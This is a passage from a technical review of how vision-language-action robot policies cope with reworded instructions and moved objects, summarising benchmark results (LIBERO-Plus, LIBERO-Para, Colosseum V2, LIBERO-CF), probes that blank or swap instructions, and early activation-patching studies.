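Wording also affected success on the other tasks. Convoluted wording made no measurable difference there, but the search found phrases that raised success by 14 points.

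### Rewriting the instruction before the robot moves

A user will not know which words a policy handles well, but software can reword the request before the policy receives it. The simplest method replaces the request with the most similar training instruction. Li and colleagues tested this on their 1,398 paraphrases, measuring similarity by the three-letter sequences that sentences share. The method chose the right instruction for 95.5% of the paraphrases, but for only 75.7% of the restructured sentences in the Spatial suite. It also works only if every request matches a task on a known list.

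Another approach is to run the policy on several wordings of the instruction and choose the action closest to all the others, a kind of majority vote. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the training instruction and 47.6% with a single paraphrase. Voting over three paraphrases gave 53.2%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Voting can average out errors that differ between wordings, but it can't correct errors they share.

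Watts and Cui have a language model write explicit rules for rewording instructions. They first collected 5,453 phrases for π0 with a score for each. Some scores came from simulated attempts, and the rest from a rougher measure, the error in the policy's predicted gripper commands on recorded demonstrations. Claude then condensed this evidence into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than "dish" and changing "onto" to "on". When a request arrives, a language model rewrites it once under these rules before the robot moves, and the policy itself stays the same. The rewriting takes about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model.

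The rules were tested on 12 tasks that had not been used to derive them. Some of the requests came from people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and asked for it in their own words, much as in the SHIFTT experiments. π0 succeeded in 23% of episodes with these requests, compared with 36% for the standard instructions. Rewriting the requests with the best type of rulebook raised the 23% to about 28%. Roughly half of that gain came from rewriting itself, since the same language model also helped when given only one generic rule.

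On LIBERO, a similar procedure raised π0.5's success on reworded instructions from 93.6% to 97.8% for ten fine-tuned tasks that had contributed no evidence to it. It made no difference for ten tasks outside the fine-tuning data. Much of the gain may come from changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove", which added 45 percentage points on about nine of the 200 test phrases. If all nine were among the 100 phrases for fine-tuned tasks, this change would account for about 4 of the 4.2 points gained.

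## Policies scored on both changes, in simulation and on hardware

Most results so far for moved objects and for reworded instructions come from different studies, with different policies and tasks. Researchers have to score the same policies on both changes to find out whether those that are more robust to one tend to be more robust to the other.

### Ten policies on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* varies seven aspects of the 40 LIBERO tasks, one at a time: the object layout, the instruction, the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background textures and the image quality. A layout change either adds unfamiliar objects or gives the target a new position and orientation. A language model rewrites the instruction by adding irrelevant remarks, replacing names with roundabout descriptions, or restating the request so that it takes more reasoning. A plate, for example, becomes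 "the flat surface used for holding food". This rewording is harsher than most paraphrases in LIBERO-Para.

The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Original | Changed layout | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| RIPT-VLA (OpenVLA-OFT with added reinforcement learning) | 97.5 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 97.6 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
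| OpenVLA-OFT, without the wrist camera | 95.3 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 63.9 | 67.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 26.8 |

On average, the policies lost 30 points when the layout changed and 25 when the instruction changed. A new camera position and a new starting pose for the arm each lowered scores by about 60 points.

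The rank correlation between the last two columns, which measure the two kinds of robustness, is 0.79 (1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders). Much of this seems to come from near-duplicates and from differences in general competence. Four of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, and OpenVLA and WorldVLA were the weakest even on the original tasks. Keeping only one version of OpenVLA-OFT and dropping those two leaves five policies, with a correlation of 0. Five policies are too few to show that the two abilities are independent.

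UniVLA and π0 show the clearest contrast. Their scores were within a point of each other before the changes, but changing the layouts lowered UniVLA's score by 61 points and π0's by 24, while changing the instructions lowered UniVLA's by 23 and π0's by 33.

The instruction scores also average over suites that differ in how much a policy needs the instruction. On the Goal suite, where the starting image doesn't reveal the task, OpenVLA-OFT scored 53% with changed instructions, compared with 81% to 99% on the other three suites. These figures come from the released version of the benchmark, which leaves out tasks that most of the baseline models solved. *LIBERO-Plus* attributes the small average loss mainly to policies ignoring the instruction, based on experiments with blank instructions and replaced goals. The 25-point average loss therefore probably understates how much these rewordings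 hurt on tasks where a policy needs the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's layout score was also lowest on Goal, at 59%.

### Distractors and displaced targets

The layout score combines two tests, adding distracting objects and displacing the target. Distractors only slightly lowered the success of π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA. Displacing the target lowered it much more, so the average understates the effect of displacement. If half of the layout episodes only added distractors, and these did not lower π0's success, its 24-point loss on the layout score would correspond to a loss of about 48 points on displaced targets.

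Only the displaced targets test unseen placements. The displacement preserves any relation the instruction mentions, so a bowl described as next to the cookie box is still next to it.

*LIBERO-Plus* interprets the small effect of distractors as a sign that these policies attend to the target, and the large effect of displacement as a sign that they have memorised its position. Memorisation could explain both results, because a policy that moves the arm to a memorised position need not respond to a new object elsewhere on the table.

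However, memorised positions may not explain the whole loss. The target's orientation changes as well as its position, so the arm may need a grasp it never practised. Emukpere and colleagues showed in their experiments that a policy can reach the right object and still fail to pick it up.

### Newer policies

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* tests six newer policies on standard LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para. Two of them, Cosmos Policy and FastWAM, are world-action models, which build on learned predictions of video as well as on recorded actions. Each score below is the average success rate, in per cent, over three complete runs:

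| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, layout | LIBERO-Plus, language | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 84.0 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 79.5 | 67.0 | 51.2 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 79.2 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 75.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9 | 74.9 | 83.9 | 74.3 |

Among the ten earlier policies, the best scores on the released version of LIBERO-Plus were 74% for layout and 81% for language. All six newer policies exceed the layout score, and all but FastWAM exceed the language score. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.5% for layout and 92.7% for language with a policy that first chooses a rough direction of movement and then refines it. The policy was not trained on LIBERO-Plus data. The best score on each change has risen by about 12 points, but the two best scores come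 from different policies.

The six policies in the table score within 1.6 points of each other on standard LIBERO, but their scores span 31 points on LIBERO-Para. Their ranking on LIBERO-Para is almost unrelated to their ranking on LIBERO-Plus. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* reports a rank correlation of 0.09 between LIBERO-Para and the average over the six LIBERO-Plus changes that do not alter the instruction.

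With layout alone, the relationship even appears to reverse. The three policies with the best layout scores have the three worst scores on LIBERO-Para, and the rank correlation is −0.54. This is weak evidence of a trade-off. If the two rankings were unrelated, this split would occur by chance one time in 20. The split also depends on a 0.3-point difference in layout score between FastWAM and UnifoLM-VLA-0, which is no larger than the variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that a policy's score on new layouts does little to predict its score on new wording.

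Three policies (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM) ran under the full official procedure. Even among these three, scores differ by up to 23 points on paraphrases, compared with 1.4 on standard LIBERO. The runs of the other three followed the procedure less closely or have not yet been checked, but the Xiaomi-Robotics-0 score is within half a point of the score Kim and colleagues measured for LIBERO-Para.

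The two language tests also rank the policies differently. Cosmos Policy comes second on LIBERO-Plus's language tasks and fifth on LIBERO-Para. Scores on LIBERO-Para are 13 points lower on average, perhaps partly because it uses only the Goal suite. The layout scores cover all four suites, so the table doesn't compare layout and LIBERO-Para's wording changes on the same tasks.

### Two changes at once

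A deployed robot may face a new object layout and a new instruction at the same time. LIBERO-Plus tests OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per pair.

For each pair of changes, *LIBERO-Plus* divides the four success rates, labelled here as in the four-cell table, by their sum T, which gives four shares p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁, and then computes:

Δ = p₁₁ − (p₁₀ + p₁₁)(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

Because the shares add up to 1, this simplifies to:

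Δ = (S₀₀S₁₁ − S₁₀S₀₁) / T²

So Δ is zero when S₁₁/S₀₀ = (S₁₀/S₀₀) × (S₀₁/S₀₀), the same rule that gave 30% for the invented policy in the four-cell example. A negative Δ means the two changes together reduce success more than independent failures would.

Δ was negative for all 15 pairs, and 12 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The table shows the five pairs that include layout. Changing the layout alone lowered success to 72%. The expected rates assume independent failures and use OpenVLA-OFT's original 97.1% success rate as the baseline.

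| Second change | Success with that change alone (%) | Expected with both (%) | Measured with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 86 | 63 | 57 |
| Lighting | 82 | 61 | 57 |
| Image noise | 72 | 53 | 45 |
| Camera position | 57 | 42 | 36 |
| Arm's starting pose | 39 | 29 | 24 |

Xie and colleagues found that adding the easier of two changes usually made little difference, but here adding image noise lowered success in changed layouts from 72% to 45%. The policies and the sizes of the changes differ between the studies, so neither pattern is a general rule.

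None of the pairs involves the instruction. The researchers left it out because they considered the language scores misleading for a policy that uses language so little. There is therefore no score for a new layout combined with a new instruction.

In their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, Sawada and Kasahara reword the instructions but don't change the object layout. Their other five changes affect the camera, the lighting, the image quality, the arm's starting pose and how accurately the arm carries out commands. They took 10 starting states for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks. From each state, they ran a policy under each change separately and then under all six together, using the same settings. They did this at three levels of severity.

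Comparing results from the same starting states shows differences that average success rates hide. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six single tests but failed the combined one from 13.5% of starting states. From another 13.75%, it failed at least one single test but passed the combined one. Its rate of passing all six single tests was therefore within 0.25 percentage points of its rate of passing the combined test, even though the two outcomes differed for 27% of starting states. This share was largest for VLA-JEPA, at 34.5%.

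These shares would not be zero even if the changes had no effect on each other. A policy that succeeded at random in 95% of episodes under every condition would pass all six single tests only 74% of the time, and its outcome would differ in the combined test for 29% of starting states. Nearly all of those differences would be from a failed single test to a combined success, whereas OpenVLA-OFT's were split evenly between the two directions. OpenVLA-OFT also doesn't choose its actions at random. Some of the differences therefore reflect real interactions between the changes, but because the test combines all six, it cannot show which ones interact.

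### Colosseum V2

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, built a simulated benchmark outside the LIBERO family, with 16 tasks for one robot arm and 12 for two arms. They trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller network with no earlier robot training, on 100 demonstrations per task. They then ran 200 episodes per task for each of 19 changes, including a paraphrased instruction and random starting poses for the objects.

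Paraphrasing the instructions lowered ACT's average success rate by less than one percentage point on both one-arm and two-arm tasks, but random starting poses clearly hurt it. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores its instructions. It still did better than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks, succeeding 29% of the time against 21% with one arm and 45% against 13% with two. A policy can evidently do comparatively well on this benchmark while barely using language.

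π0.5 lost ground with both changes, but the published figures mix units. For the two-armed tasks, the loss from paraphrasing appears as 24.0 in one place and as a relative loss of 63.6% in another. The 24.0 must therefore be in percentage points. If both figures cover the same tasks, π0.5 started from a success rate of about 38% on them. That is far above its overall 13%, presumably because the averages in percentage points exclude tasks on which a policy initially succeeded less than 10% of the time.

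The loss from random poses is given only as 51.4%, with no indication of whether this is a relative loss or a drop in percentage points. A policy that starts at 38% can't lose 51 percentage points, so the figure is almost certainly relative and corresponds to roughly 19 points. On that reading, π0.5 lost about 64% of its successes on the two-armed tasks to paraphrasing and 51% to new poses. Comparing 24.0 with 51.4 directly would wrongly suggest that new poses did more harm. The one-armed losses, 19.2 for paraphrasing and 12.9 for new poses, are hard to compare because the unit of the second is unclear.

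### Trials on real robots

Morgan and colleagues also compared their simulation with a real arm. They trained one ACT policy on five one-armed tasks and ran 20 trials per task under each of seven conditions. Success in simulation accounted for about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). Simulation and hardware agreed better on the relative effects of the changes, differing by 12 percentage points on average when each success rate was divided by the rate for the unchanged task.

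However, the seven conditions were the unchanged task, a missing instruction, and changes to colours, lighting or object size. None involved new poses or paraphrases. The comparison therefore gives some reason to trust the benchmark in general, but no direct evidence that its results for moved objects or reworded instructions carry over to a real robot.

Gao and colleagues tested both changes on hardware, in 885 trials. Their policies mostly generalised poorly to changed instructions, even though they were built on language models, and larger language models helped only modestly. Except when the camera moved, the policies performed better under changes that affected only the image than under changes that required a new movement, such as a displaced target. The instruction changes, however, included references such as "object in sink" as well as plain rewording. The trials were also spread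 over several policies and many kinds of change, so there were few for any one combination.

*Spa-Bench* separates the two changes more cleanly. It uses 900 real-robot trials per policy on six tasks. Each task has 20 trials with familiar arrangements of objects and 50 with new ones. Ten of the new arrangements per task are then repeated with paraphrases of two kinds of instruction, which gives 120 paraphrased trials in total. The operators put the objects back in the same places by hand for each policy.

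Because the paraphrases are tested with new arrangements, this design measures the phrasing loss in the bottom row of the four-cell table. At a success rate of 50%, the difference between the 120 paraphrased trials and the 120 matching ones has a standard error of about 6.5 points, or somewhat less if repeating the arrangements reduces the noise. A phrasing loss of 5 points would therefore be hard to detect, even with 900 trials per policy.

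Other hardware tests usually vary only the placement. Wei and colleagues, for instance, had their robot find a sponge and wipe a stain, each at a random place on a table, but did not vary the wording of the instruction.

### Why a larger loss does not show a larger weakness

The difference between the two losses does not show whether a policy is worse at language or at placement. Each loss depends on the size of the change the experimenter makes, and there is no common unit for how far the objects move and how much the sentence changes.

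In the earlier results, π0.5's loss grew from under 10 points to about 90 as Singh and Kanjilal moved the objects further, and from 9 points to 42 on LIBERO-Para when the paraphrases replaced the object's name. Comparing the short moves with the new names makes wording look like the greater weakness, while comparing the long moves with the original names makes placement look worse.

Physical changes at least have a natural scale. Sawada and Kasahara measure shifts in the arm's starting position in units of 2.57 centimetres, based on the spacing between the benchmark's stored starting states. Their three severity levels are 2, 4 and 8 units. An experimenter could similarly measure object displacement in multiples of the training region's width.

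Changes to sentences could only be graded in levels that build on each other. The mildest level replaces some words, the middle level also changes the structure of phrases, and the strongest also recasts the whole sentence. Dividing the size of a change by the variation in the training data would not work, because LIBERO has only one sentence per task and therefore no variation. LIBERO-Para's distance D gives each paraphrase a number, but nothing determines how many centimetres of object displacement a distance of 0.3 corresponds to.

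Each score also depends on which examples the test includes. In *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT kept around 65% of its original success under some changes to the wording, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting content. Its average language score therefore depends on how many such instructions the test has. For the released version of LIBERO-Plus, the developers started with 2,000 candidate tasks per change, removed those that most baseline models could solve, and balanced the rest. This left about three quarters of the layout and language tasks but only 54% of the background tasks. The severity of each change thus depends partly on which tasks the 2025 models could solve. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus as two different test distributions and does not pool scores from different benchmarks.

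On LIBERO-Plus, UniVLA scored 36 points lower than π0 when layouts changed and 11 points higher when instructions changed. Because both policies were run on the same tests, the units used to measure the changes don't affect which policy did better on either test, though a different set of examples might.

An experimenter could find out which weakness matters more for a particular robot by sampling layouts and requests from the place where it will work. Both losses would then be shares of the tasks the robot would fail there, so comparing them would make sense. Placement might matter more in a home where one person always uses the same few phrases but leaves things everywhere, while a robot at a fixed counter that takes requests from strangers might fail more often because of wording.

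## Tests that remove or swap the instruction

A policy that understands many wordings and a policy that ignores the instruction can score equally well on paraphrases. An experimenter can distinguish them by removing the instruction or changing the task it describes, then checking whether the robot behaves differently. Some researchers who did this concluded that robot policies ignore language, which is hard to reconcile with the large drops in performance on reworded instructions in LIBERO-Para.

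### How training can make the instruction redundant

If every scene in the training data has only one task, the image o determines the instruction l. Then p(a | o, l) = p(a | o) throughout the data, so a policy can fit it without using the instruction.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on how much the actions can depend on the instruction once the image is known:

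I(l; a | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | a, o) ≤ H(l | o)

H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, and I(l; a | o) is how much of that uncertainty the action removes. With one task per scene, H(l | o) is zero, so I(l; a | o) is zero too. In LIBERO's Goal suite, ten equally common tasks start from practically the same image, so I(l; a | o) can be at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

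Lian and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on scenes with one task each cannot learn to depend on the instruction. The inequality does not support a conclusion this strong, because it describes only the data, not the network. If the image and the instruction each identify the task, a policy could just as well rely on the instruction.

They also trained a policy on images alone, using demonstrations by a simulated humanoid robot, and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions.

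The result was different when they trained on two large collections of real-robot recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks unlike the training scenes. The policy without language almost never succeeded, while the standard version reached 55.2%, so the instruction was evidently not redundant there.

### Blank and meaningless instructions

Training a policy without language shows how much a benchmark requires language. Researchers have to remove the instructions at test time to find out whether an already trained policy uses them.

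*LIBERO-Plus* reports that OpenVLA-OFT's score on the Object suite hardly changed when the instructions were blank, and concludes that the policy behaves in practice like one with no language input. The policy also lost little when instructions were reworded. The paper rejects good language understanding as the explanation because of the blank-instruction result, and keyword matching because the policy still did well when everyday descriptions replaced the key words.

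Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran the blank test on three policies and published the scores for each suite. The table also includes the LIBERO policies of Lian and colleagues, one of which never received an instruction, even in training (success rates in per cent):

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of Lian and colleagues | Given | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
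| The same design | Absent in training and testing | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank in testing | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Blank in testing | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Blank in testing | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

Without an instruction, every policy does very badly on the Goal suite. A policy that can't tell the suite's ten tasks apart should succeed about one time in ten, and three of the four policies do. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that removing the instruction significantly lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success only on the Long suite. This is hard to believe given the other results, and a mislabelled suite would explain it.

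OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well on Object with a blank instruction, but π0 loses 72 points. The policy trained without language shows that the images contain enough information to solve these tasks, but π0 evidently didn't learn to rely on them alone.

Zhou and colleagues also used a task from the Object suite for their gibberish test, in which the arm moved almost as usual when given the instruction "xxx". They conclude that the policy uses the scene to recall a memorised movement and that the instruction contributes little. This may well be right for that task. But the test is a single example from the suite where the scene reveals most about the task, so it provides little evidence about policies in scenes with several possible tasks.

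In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had earlier replaced the words in instructions with gibberish on VIMA-Bench, where instructions combine words with pictures of the objects. One of their better policies succeeded in 82.7% of episodes on the easiest level with the original instructions. Its success rate fell to 56.7% with random words and 50.8% with random letters, both still above chance. They interpret this as insensitivity to language, but the pictures stayed in the instruction and still showed which objects the task involved.

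Another weakness of blank and garbled instructions is that they are unlike anything in the training data. A policy that normally follows its instruction might fall back on the usual task for the scene when the instruction is blank or garbled, so success in these tests doesn't prove that the policy ignores meaningful instructions.

### New requests in familiar scenes

Another approach is to request a different task that the robot could do in the same scene. *LIBERO-Plus* did this on Object by changing both the instruction and the success check, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero. In the recorded examples, the robot still carried out the original task, such as picking up the soup when asked for butter.

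These are new-goal tests, so a low score could also mean that the policy understood the request but couldn't carry it out. Fang and colleagues addressed this by also recording whether the robot did the scene's original task instead. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. The averages, in per cent, are:

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Touched the original task's object | Completed the original task |
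|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT did the original task instead of the requested one in more than three quarters of the episodes, and poor motor skills cannot explain this. π0 and π0.5 responded to the request more often, but they often touched the right object and then failed to complete the task.

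The original object seems to draw the arm towards it. Fang and colleagues removed that object from the scene in one group of 15 tasks, without changing the new instructions. The share of episodes in which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over the three policies, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, built a benchmark around the idea of giving each scene many tasks. If k tasks share a scene and no outcome satisfies two of them, a policy that ignores the instruction can average at most 1/k, because it behaves the same way whatever the request. They added 59 tasks to the 40 standard ones, keeping each scene's starting state and changing only the request. They then ran π0.5 20 times on each task:

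| Tasks | Number of tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 40 | 93.8 |
| All new tasks | 59 | 21.4 |
| New object to pick up | 38 | 29.3 |
| New destination | 13 | 0.0 |
| Another object of the same kind, identified by its position | 5 | 11.0 |
| Opening a drawer instead | 3 | 31.7 |

Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 largely ignores language. But it scored 21.4% on the new tasks, where a policy that always did the original task would score zero, so the instruction had some effect. Most of the successes came from picking up a new object in the Object and Goal scenes, at 38% and 34%. In the Spatial scenes, π0.5 did this in only 3 of 160 episodes.

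π0.5 also failed all 260 episodes with a new destination. All but one of these 13 tasks use scenes from Spatial, where every training instruction ends with putting the bowl on the plate. The policy had met "put the bowl on the stove" in the Goal suite, but it didn't transfer that request to a scene where the destination had never varied.

### Giving the policy another task's instruction

In their wrong-instruction probe, Li and colleagues give the policy the training instruction of another task in the same suite. They keep the scene, the starting state and the success check of the original task, so the probe needs neither nonsense text nor a new goal. If the robot still completes the original task, it didn't need the correct instruction to do so.

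The language share is the fraction of the policy's success that disappears:

language share = (correct − wrong) / correct

Here "correct" is the success rate with the right instruction, and "wrong" is the success rate with the other task's instruction. On the Spatial suite, base OpenVLA (without the OFT recipe) succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the right instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one. Its language share is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%.

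The language share also limits how much paraphrasing can cost, under one assumption. Write C for the success rate with the correct instruction, W for the wrong one and P for a paraphrase. If a paraphrase misleads the policy no more than another task's instruction does, then P ≥ W, and therefore:

C − P ≤ C − W = language share × C

OpenVLA-OFT, for example, scored 98.0% on Object with the right instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one, so a paraphrase could lower its score by at most 1.6 points. A small drop on paraphrased instructions is not evidence that the model understands them.

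The assumption could fail if a strange sentence disrupted a policy more than a fluent but wrong one. Something like this may have happened in LIBERO-MOR, where distracting content left OpenVLA-OFT with 0.4% of its original success.

Li and colleagues applied the probe to three policies on all four suites and measured the points lost to a single paraphrase in each case. The last column is that loss divided by C − W, the number of points that depend on the instruction. They left the column blank where C − W was below 10.

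| Policy | Suite | Correct instruction (%) | Wrong instruction (%) | Language share (%) | Phrasing loss (points) | Loss as a share of C − W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2 | 1.6 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 10.4 | 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0 | 87.0 | 8 | 3.0 | – |
| Base OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6 | 2.4 | 97 | 38.0 | 46 |
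| Base OpenVLA | Object | 87.6 | 1.2 | 99 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Base OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 36.8 | 48 |
| Base OpenVLA | Long | 55.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 19.0 | 35 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8 | 72.4 | 27 | 1.2 | 5 |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0 | 32.0 | 67 | −1.0 | −2 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2 | 0.0 | 100 | 7.2 | 7 |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0 | 58.0 | 39 | 4.0 | 11 |

For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the phrasing loss is distinguishable from zero only on Goal. Most rates come from 250 episodes, but the rates on Long and for π0.5 on Object come from 100. Two runs of base OpenVLA on Long with the correct instruction differed by 5 points, so small differences on Long mean little.

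When given the wrong instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded more often in scenes that revealed more about the right task. On Object, it fetched the right item 96% of the time when told to fetch a different one. On Spatial, where the scene has two identical bowls, it succeeded 74% of the time, more than the 50% expected from choosing a bowl at random. On Goal, where neither the scene nor the wrong instruction identifies the right task, it never succeeded.

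In four of the ten Object tasks, the wrong instruction names an item that isn't in the scene, so the robot could not have carried it out. Excluding these tasks hardly changes the results, with OpenVLA-OFT at 96.0% and base OpenVLA at 2.0%. On Long, none of the wrong instructions fits the scene, so the language share there measures how a policy responds to an impossible request. Doing the scene's usual task when the request is impossible is weaker evidence of ignoring language than fetching the soup when the requested butter is visible.

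### Why some studies find indifference and others collapse

The apparent contradiction comes largely from the choice of tasks. LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal suite, where a policy must use the instruction, whereas the average in *LIBERO-Plus* includes suites where a policy like OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs it. Even with one set of weights for all the suites, π0.5 has a language share of 27% on Spatial and 100% on Goal.

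The reworded tasks in *LIBERO-Plus* provide an independent check. Seven of the ten policies tested score lowest on the Goal suite. Base OpenVLA, which needs the instruction in all four suites, scores between 21% and 28% on each.

When much of a policy's success depends on the instruction, rewording the instruction can lower that success, but the size of this share doesn't determine how much is lost. On Goal, paraphrasing removes almost half of the instruction-dependent success for base OpenVLA, compared with 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5. The two stronger policies can therefore follow most of these rewordings, and their stable scores elsewhere don't come only from ignoring the text. However, these paraphrases were meant to keep the object references, so they are milder than the new object names in LIBERO-Para.

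That may also explain why paraphrasing didn't hurt π0.5 on Object, despite its language share of 67%. The ten instructions there differ only in the item's name, so a policy that used only the name would perform just as well.

It is less clear why base OpenVLA depends on the instruction so much more than OpenVLA-OFT. Both started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same demonstrations, so if one-task scenes always taught policies to ignore language, base OpenVLA should have learned to ignore it too. OpenVLA-OFT also receives wrist-camera images and readings of the robot's physical state, and it predicts actions differently, but Li and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

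Base OpenVLA may also depend on the instruction without understanding it well. A policy that failed whenever the instruction didn't match the scene would have a language share near 100% and do much worse on paraphrased instructions. The probe records only whether the robot completed the original task, so it can't distinguish a robot that followed the wrong instruction from one that moved aimlessly.

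The language share is an upper limit on how much success requires the correct instruction, because a fluent wrong instruction can send the arm to the wrong object, whereas a blank one doesn't direct it to another object. On Object, π0.5 scored 56.6% with a blank instruction and 32.0% with a wrong one. Using the blank score instead would lower its language share from 67% to about 42%. The blank test is also imperfect, because the policy never trained on empty instructions.

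All these shares come from LIBERO, where fine-tuning used a single sentence per task. Policies trained on more varied language, or tested on real robots, may behave differently.

### Words tied to places and movements

A policy may respond to every change of instruction without connecting the words to what it sees. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this with a coffee-making task that recombines colours and positions but uses only familiar movements. The policies' choices consistently differed from the 50% expected by chance, so the words did affect behaviour. In some cases, though, "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was.

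In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between object names and places. They changed the requested object in each of five scenes from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third policy, TurboVLA, went to the place used in the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene, although it was now somewhere else.

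A position swap with the original instruction can't distinguish these two habits, because both send the arm to the same spot. In Zhang and colleagues' test, five of the six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

This behaviour in the π models closely resembles that of the replay agent in the toy example. With two objects on the table, that agent would have a language share of 100%, because the wrong instruction would always send it to the wrong object, even though it does not observe the scene.

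## What measurements inside the networks show

Most of the policies Zhang and colleagues tested closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. A policy might do this because it can't find the object in its new place, or because it finds the object but goes to the old place anyway. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have begun to examine what the networks compute as they turn an image and an instruction into a movement. Nearly all of this work dates from the second half of 2026.

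### Reading activations and copying them

An activation is a number that a network computes partway through its calculation, such as an entry in the vector for a word or an image patch. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 each consist of a vision-language model and a second network, often called the action expert, which uses the first network's activations to generate movements.

A linear probe tests what information a network's activations contain. The researcher records activations from many runs, fits a weighted sum of them to predict, for example, a mug's position, and checks the predictions on other runs. Accurate predictions show that the information is present, but the policy may not use it.

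Activation patching tests whether the policy uses the information. To find out where "fire up the stove" goes wrong, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Run the policy on "turn on the stove" and store its activations.
2. Run it on "fire up the stove" with the same image, so that only the wording differs.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the activations at one layer, or for one word, with the stored ones.
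4. Compare the resulting movement with the movements from the first two runs.

If the agent then moves as it did in the first run, the wording affects its movement through the overwritten activations. The same method can test the effect of moving an object, by changing the image and keeping the instruction the same. A related method, masking, stops one group of vectors from receiving information from another.

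These interventions establish cause and effect only for the pairs of runs tested. They don't predict what the policy will do in an untested scene.

### Five ways to alter an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers of the action expert where language affects the movement. They took 10,000 time steps from demonstrations of LIBERO's Long suite and altered the instructions in five ways:

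| Alteration | What changes |
|---|---|
| Synonym | A verb or noun becomes another word with the same meaning |
| More general word | For example, "apple" becomes "fruit" |
| Reversed direction | For example, "left" becomes "right" |
| Absent object | The instruction names something that is in no LIBERO scene |
| Empty | The policy receives no instruction |

For each layer, researchers estimated how much restoring the original activations would change the error, meaning the gap between the predicted and demonstrated movements. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted weakly to instructions that used more general words or named absent objects, but strongly to empty instructions and most strongly to reversed directions. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Most of the effect arose in the early layers of GR00T N1.7, and in the earliest and some later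 layers of π0.5.

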